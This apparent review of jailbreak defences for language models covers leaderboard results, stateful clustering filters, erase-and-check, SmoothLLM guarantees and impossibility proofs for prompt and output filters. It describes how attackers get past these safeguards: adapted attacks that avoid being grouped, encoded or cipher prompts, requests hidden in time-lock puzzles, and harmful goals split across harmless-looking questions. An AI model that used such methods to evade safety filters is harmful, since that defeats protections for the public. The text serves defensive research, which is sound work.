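The cost estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* come from a large test of static attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen with expert guidance. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field.

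| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues recommend putting independent filters on prompts and answers, and monitoring the model's reasoning and activations. They didn't switch off individual layers of defence in their test, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. The test also excluded attacks that revise a prompt after seeing the model's response, including the kind that AISI announced.

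OpenAI's figures suggest that the outer layers matter. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it in that field. Its classifiers, some of which read activations, may have stopped attacks that the model itself would have answered, but this is only a guess because the two tests used different attacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% in OpenAI's tests after new safety training. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily when it considers a user high-risk.

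Computer Weekly reported that AISI had found a way past every system it tested, but that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. Outsiders could need much longer, because these experts have had advantages that most attackers lack. OpenAI, for example, gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off some protections so that they could test others separately.

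### Can a defence recognise repeated attempts?

Most filters judge each request or conversation separately, so an attacker can keep trying until something works. In the tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, preventing repeated attempts would have helped much more than hiding the replies from the attacker. With Qwen, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 of 100 sampled goals when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't, compared with 11 on fixed prompts.

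A stateful defence uses a record of earlier requests to judge new ones. It seems well suited to automated attacks, which often send hundreds of similar prompts. Any one of them might look harmless, but the series is much more suspicious. Researchers first tried this with image classifiers, by flagging users whose new images were too similar to their earlier ones. The method is harder to apply to text because people can word the same request in many ways, and different ordinary users also send similar requests. A provider also has to compare requests across accounts, since one attacker can use several.

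Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a defence that groups similar requests:

1. One language model decides whether to block each request on its own.
2. The defence computes the request's embedding and adds the request to the group whose average embedding is most similar. If no group is similar enough, it starts a new one.
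3. When a group reaches five requests, a second language model reads a sample and judges whether they form an attack.
4. If so, the defence blocks every later request that falls into that group.

Sabolić and colleagues ran PAIR and AISI's automated attack on 35 harmful goals. The attackers learned only whether the defence had blocked each request. An attack counted as successful if a harmful request got past the defence, whether or not a target model would have answered it.

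| Attack | Single-request filter | Stateful defence, ordinary attack | Stateful defence, best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |
| AISI's automated attack | 77% | 0% | 100% |

The defence worked very well until Sabolić and colleagues adapted the attacks to it. They either prevented the defence from recognising related requests as a group or made the group look harmless. One adapted attack still succeeded at least 89% of the time when the attacker used a different embedding model from the defender's. A second stateful defence, which also compared summaries of the requests, stopped the ordinary version of AISI's attack completely but failed against an adapted version 94% of the time.

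The stateful defence also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the single-request filter. Once it has blocked a group, it may refuse anyone who asks about a similar subject. An attacker could exploit this to disrupt the service. With 250 requests, about 0.1% of the traffic, Sabolić and colleagues raised the false positive rate by roughly five percentage points.

These results don't rule out stateful defences in general. Sabolić and colleagues used general-purpose models instead of classifiers trained for the task, and their defence had no information about the accounts that sent the requests. A provider could also investigate the accounts behind a suspicious group of requests instead of blocking everyone whose requests look similar. This would reduce the harm to ordinary users, but an attacker who avoids being grouped would still escape notice.

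Some attacks don't need repeated attempts at one request. *The Trojan Knowledge* describes an attack that spreads a harmful goal over a series of harmless-looking questions, and reports success rates above 95% against commercial models.

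## Can a defence be proved to work, or proved impossible?

Researchers have proved that some defences work against narrow kinds of attack, such as adding up to 20 tokens to the end of a request. None of the proofs described here covers every way of rewording a request. Other researchers have proved that fast filters can't protect certain models, but they designed those models for the proof, so the result doesn't show that filters fail for ordinary models.

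### Erase-and-check

In erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, a filter examines shortened versions of a prompt as well as the prompt itself. Any filter that labels text as harmful or safe will do. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, the method works as follows:

1. It runs the filter on the whole prompt.
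2. It deletes the last token and runs the filter on the rest, then repeats this until it has deleted d tokens.
3. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

Suppose an attacker adds seven tokens to a harmful request. After seven deletions, exactly the original request remains. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, erase-and-check blocks the prompt, whatever the seven tokens were. So for a harmful request R and any suffix a of at most d tokens,

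Pr(erase-and-check blocks R + a) ≥ Pr(the filter flags R)

This holds even for attacks nobody has invented yet, and an operator can find the guaranteed detection rate by testing the filter on plain harmful requests. On requests from AdvBench, the rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier based on DistilBERT. When Kumar and colleagues ran the classifier without the extra checks, GCG suffixes of 20 tokens got every harmful request past it.

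The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a prompt of 40 tokens, up to 20 of them added by the attacker, the numbers are:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 619 billion |

With the small classifier, covering a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, but covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds, even on very short test prompts.

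Every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged harmless text 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, 21 checks would flag 10% of harmless prompts and 611 would flag 95%. In practice the errors overlap, because the checked versions of a prompt are so similar. Kumar and colleagues found false positive rates of about 2–3% when checking for suffixes. They had trained the classifier on shortened harmless prompts and told Llama 2 to label incomplete requests as not harmful. But their harmless prompts were mostly plain questions about subjects such as Marie Curie and solar energy. "How do I steal second base in softball?" could be more likely to be flagged, since deleting the last few words leaves "How do I steal".

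The guarantee covers only added tokens, and an attacker can add more than the limit of d. PAIR and TAP rewrite the request, so deleting tokens may not recover wording that the filter recognises. The 100% detection rate was measured on only 120 requests, written in the same style as the classifier's training examples.

### SmoothLLM's guarantee

SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt, has a guarantee based on probability. Let α be the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. If the copies succeed or fail independently, the probability that the defence holds is the chance that at least half of the N copies fail:

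Pr(defence holds) = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and an α of 0.8, the sum is 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, or about 0.94. With 11 copies it rises to 0.99. But voting helps only if α is above one half. If α is 0.4, the defence holds 32% of the time with five copies and 25% with 11.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails if at least k of its characters change and always works otherwise. This makes α the chance that at least k changes land in the suffix. Their prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If SmoothLLM replaces 10% of the characters, α is about 0.8 when k is 8, but only about 0.1 when k is 12. With five copies, the chance that the defence holds falls from about 93% to less than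 1%.

The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how fragile the suffix is, and an attacker can search for a less fragile one. Robey and colleagues tried a version of GCG developed against a simplified SmoothLLM, and it did no better than ordinary GCG. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack and is not part of the proof.

Robey and colleagues call their assumption a simplifying one, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that it rarely holds. When they changed more and more characters in GCG and PAIR prompts, the success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero at some point. They therefore allow a copy with at least k changes to succeed with a probability of up to ε, which gives

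α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k changes land in the suffix)

In their example, changing six characters cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 to below 5%, so k is 6 and ε is 0.05. They suggest ten copies to make the defence hold at least 95% of the time, although their formula implies that three would be enough.

This version is more realistic, but the 5% is an average over many suffixes. The average would be the same if one suffix in 20 still worked after almost any change and the rest always failed. Voting wouldn't help against the suffixes that still worked, and an attacker would keep those. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

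### Do newer guarantees cover changes in meaning?

Two papers from 2026 go further, but neither provides a guarantee against arbitrary rewording. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step to SmoothLLM. Their defence makes random changes to each copy, then tidies it up, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, before the target model sees it. They also prove a condition for any defence that votes over altered copies, including paraphrased ones. The defence holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

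α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

For a 95% guarantee with ten copies, Lin and colleagues' condition requires an α of at least 0.89. They call this bound tight, but the binomial formula shows that 0.70 is enough. With five copies, their condition requires an α above 1, which is impossible, while the binomial formula requires only 0.81.

The larger problem is that the condition doesn't establish the value of α. Researchers can measure how often paraphrasing defeats a set of PAIR prompts, but that measurement proves nothing about the next prompt, which might still work after most paraphrases.

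The other paper, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), calls its method "Certified Semantic Smoothing". It runs the model many times, hiding a random selection of tokens each time, and takes a vote on the results. Despite the name, the guarantee covers a limited number of changed tokens, not changes in meaning. It isn't a black-box defence, because the operator has to retrain the model and control which tokens it can attend to.

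Cheng and colleagues report guarantees that cover an average of more than 14 changed tokens when the model sees 70% of the tokens in each trial, but their proof doesn't support this. The model would see any given token in 70% of the trials, so one changed token could affect most of the votes. The condition they derive in the proof is stricter than the one in their theorem, and at this setting it can't guarantee safety against even one change.

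A limit on how many characters or tokens an attacker can change is convenient for a proof because it sets a clear boundary on the attack. Rewording has no such boundary, since two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

### A model that no fast filter can protect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fast prompt filter can work for every model. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Writing the harmful prompts takes about as long as writing the harmless ones.

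The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers. In the best-known design, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, and each step depends on the previous result, but the puzzle's creator knows a shortcut. The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that either exists, but cryptographers commonly assume that both do.

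The proof works by hiding a harmful request in the random choices behind a harmless-looking prompt. A program that writes varied prompts makes some choices at random. If a locked puzzle containing the request replaces the random numbers, the prompt still looks like any other. A filter that could spot the difference could also tell the puzzle from random numbers, and under the proof's assumptions nothing much faster than the solver can do that. The model in the proof has enough time to recover the choices from the prompt, solve the puzzle and answer the hidden request.

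The theorem therefore depends on a gap in computing power. If the filter could run for as long as the model does, it could solve the puzzle too. Most guard models are much smaller than the models they protect, so the gap is realistic for them. The theorem doesn't cover defences such as SAID, which have no such gap because they put the prompt to the target model itself. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem that apply to much slower filters, but in these the model helps the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

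Another of their theorems applies to filters that rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it. It relies on watermarks, hidden signals in a text that survive certain kinds of editing. If a watermark can survive every edit a filter is allowed to make, a harmful request can survive those edits too. No known watermark survives all possible edits, so a filter that rewrites a prompt thoroughly enough might still work.

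### What the theorem leaves open

If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every model. This matters to a firm or regulator that has to rely on a filter without being able to inspect the model behind it. A filter could still work well for a particular model. The proof uses a model built to look for hidden puzzles in ordinary-looking text. The theorem doesn't show that any real model does this, and it doesn't provide an efficient way to find attacks on a model that doesn't. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem.

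Ball and colleagues accept that the model may seem contrived, but reply that flaws which seemed equally artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't show how likely such a model is to arise by accident.

There is better evidence that the gap in computing power matters in practice. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which requests written in a simple cipher got past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, because the models could decode them and the filters couldn't. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), a revised version of their paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues tested two guard models on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts as written and 66–88% when encoded, depending on the code.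 ShieldGemma let through 79% as written and 78–92% when encoded.

These experiments show that a filter can miss a request that the model can decode, but this result is much weaker than the theorem. An encoded prompt looks unusual, so an operator could block any text that the filter can't decode. That wouldn't stop the harmful prompts in the theorem, because they look like ordinary text.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. Their theorem doesn't establish this for ordinary models, because it gives no estimate of how much computation a filter needs when the model isn't designed to defeat it.

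### Filters that check the answer

Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. For any model, they construct another that is about as fast and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers.

This result relies on an unusual definition of harm, although it sounds stronger than the result for prompts. An answer counts as harmful if it contains a locked puzzle with harmful content inside. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure of harm. In the proof, the time needed to open the puzzle grows exponentially with the model's running time, and someone who wanted instructions from a jailbroken model would have to wait that long too. A user with more computing time than the filter could open a puzzle that takes less time, but the operator could respond by giving the filter more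 time.

The result is more relevant to answers whose harm is hard to recognise even in plain language. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. A filter might not predict the harm, which might become clear only after a company had carried out the plan.

### Is it possible to judge what an output means?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already argued that a perfect output filter is impossible. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a particular property. A filter would have to do this to recognise all malicious code.

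Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and output. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter could catch all malicious code by blocking everything it can't verify as safe, but it would also block some harmless code.

Their second argument does apply to outputs of limited length. Suppose that a model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, and that the filter has no information about which one the user can undo. Any text might then be a disguised harmful answer, so a filter that had to block all such answers would have to block everything. The only consistent rules are therefore to allow everything or nothing.

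This is also a worst case. To turn a particular harmful answer into a particular cake recipe, the user would need to know both texts in advance, and so wouldn't need the model. A real attacker would have to use a general method such as encryption, which usually produces text that looks strange. A filter that reads the prompt might also see the instructions for the transformation. Glukhov and colleagues respond that the instructions could be a complicated program, which the filter might have to run to find out what it does. Another limitation of this argument is that the model and the user need to share a secret, which the construction by Ball and colleagues doesn't require.

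Glukhov and colleagues also point out that even a perfect filter can't stop a user from assembling a harmful program out of acceptable answers from separate conversations. They therefore propose treating misuse as a computer security problem, by controlling who can use a model and monitoring what users do with it.
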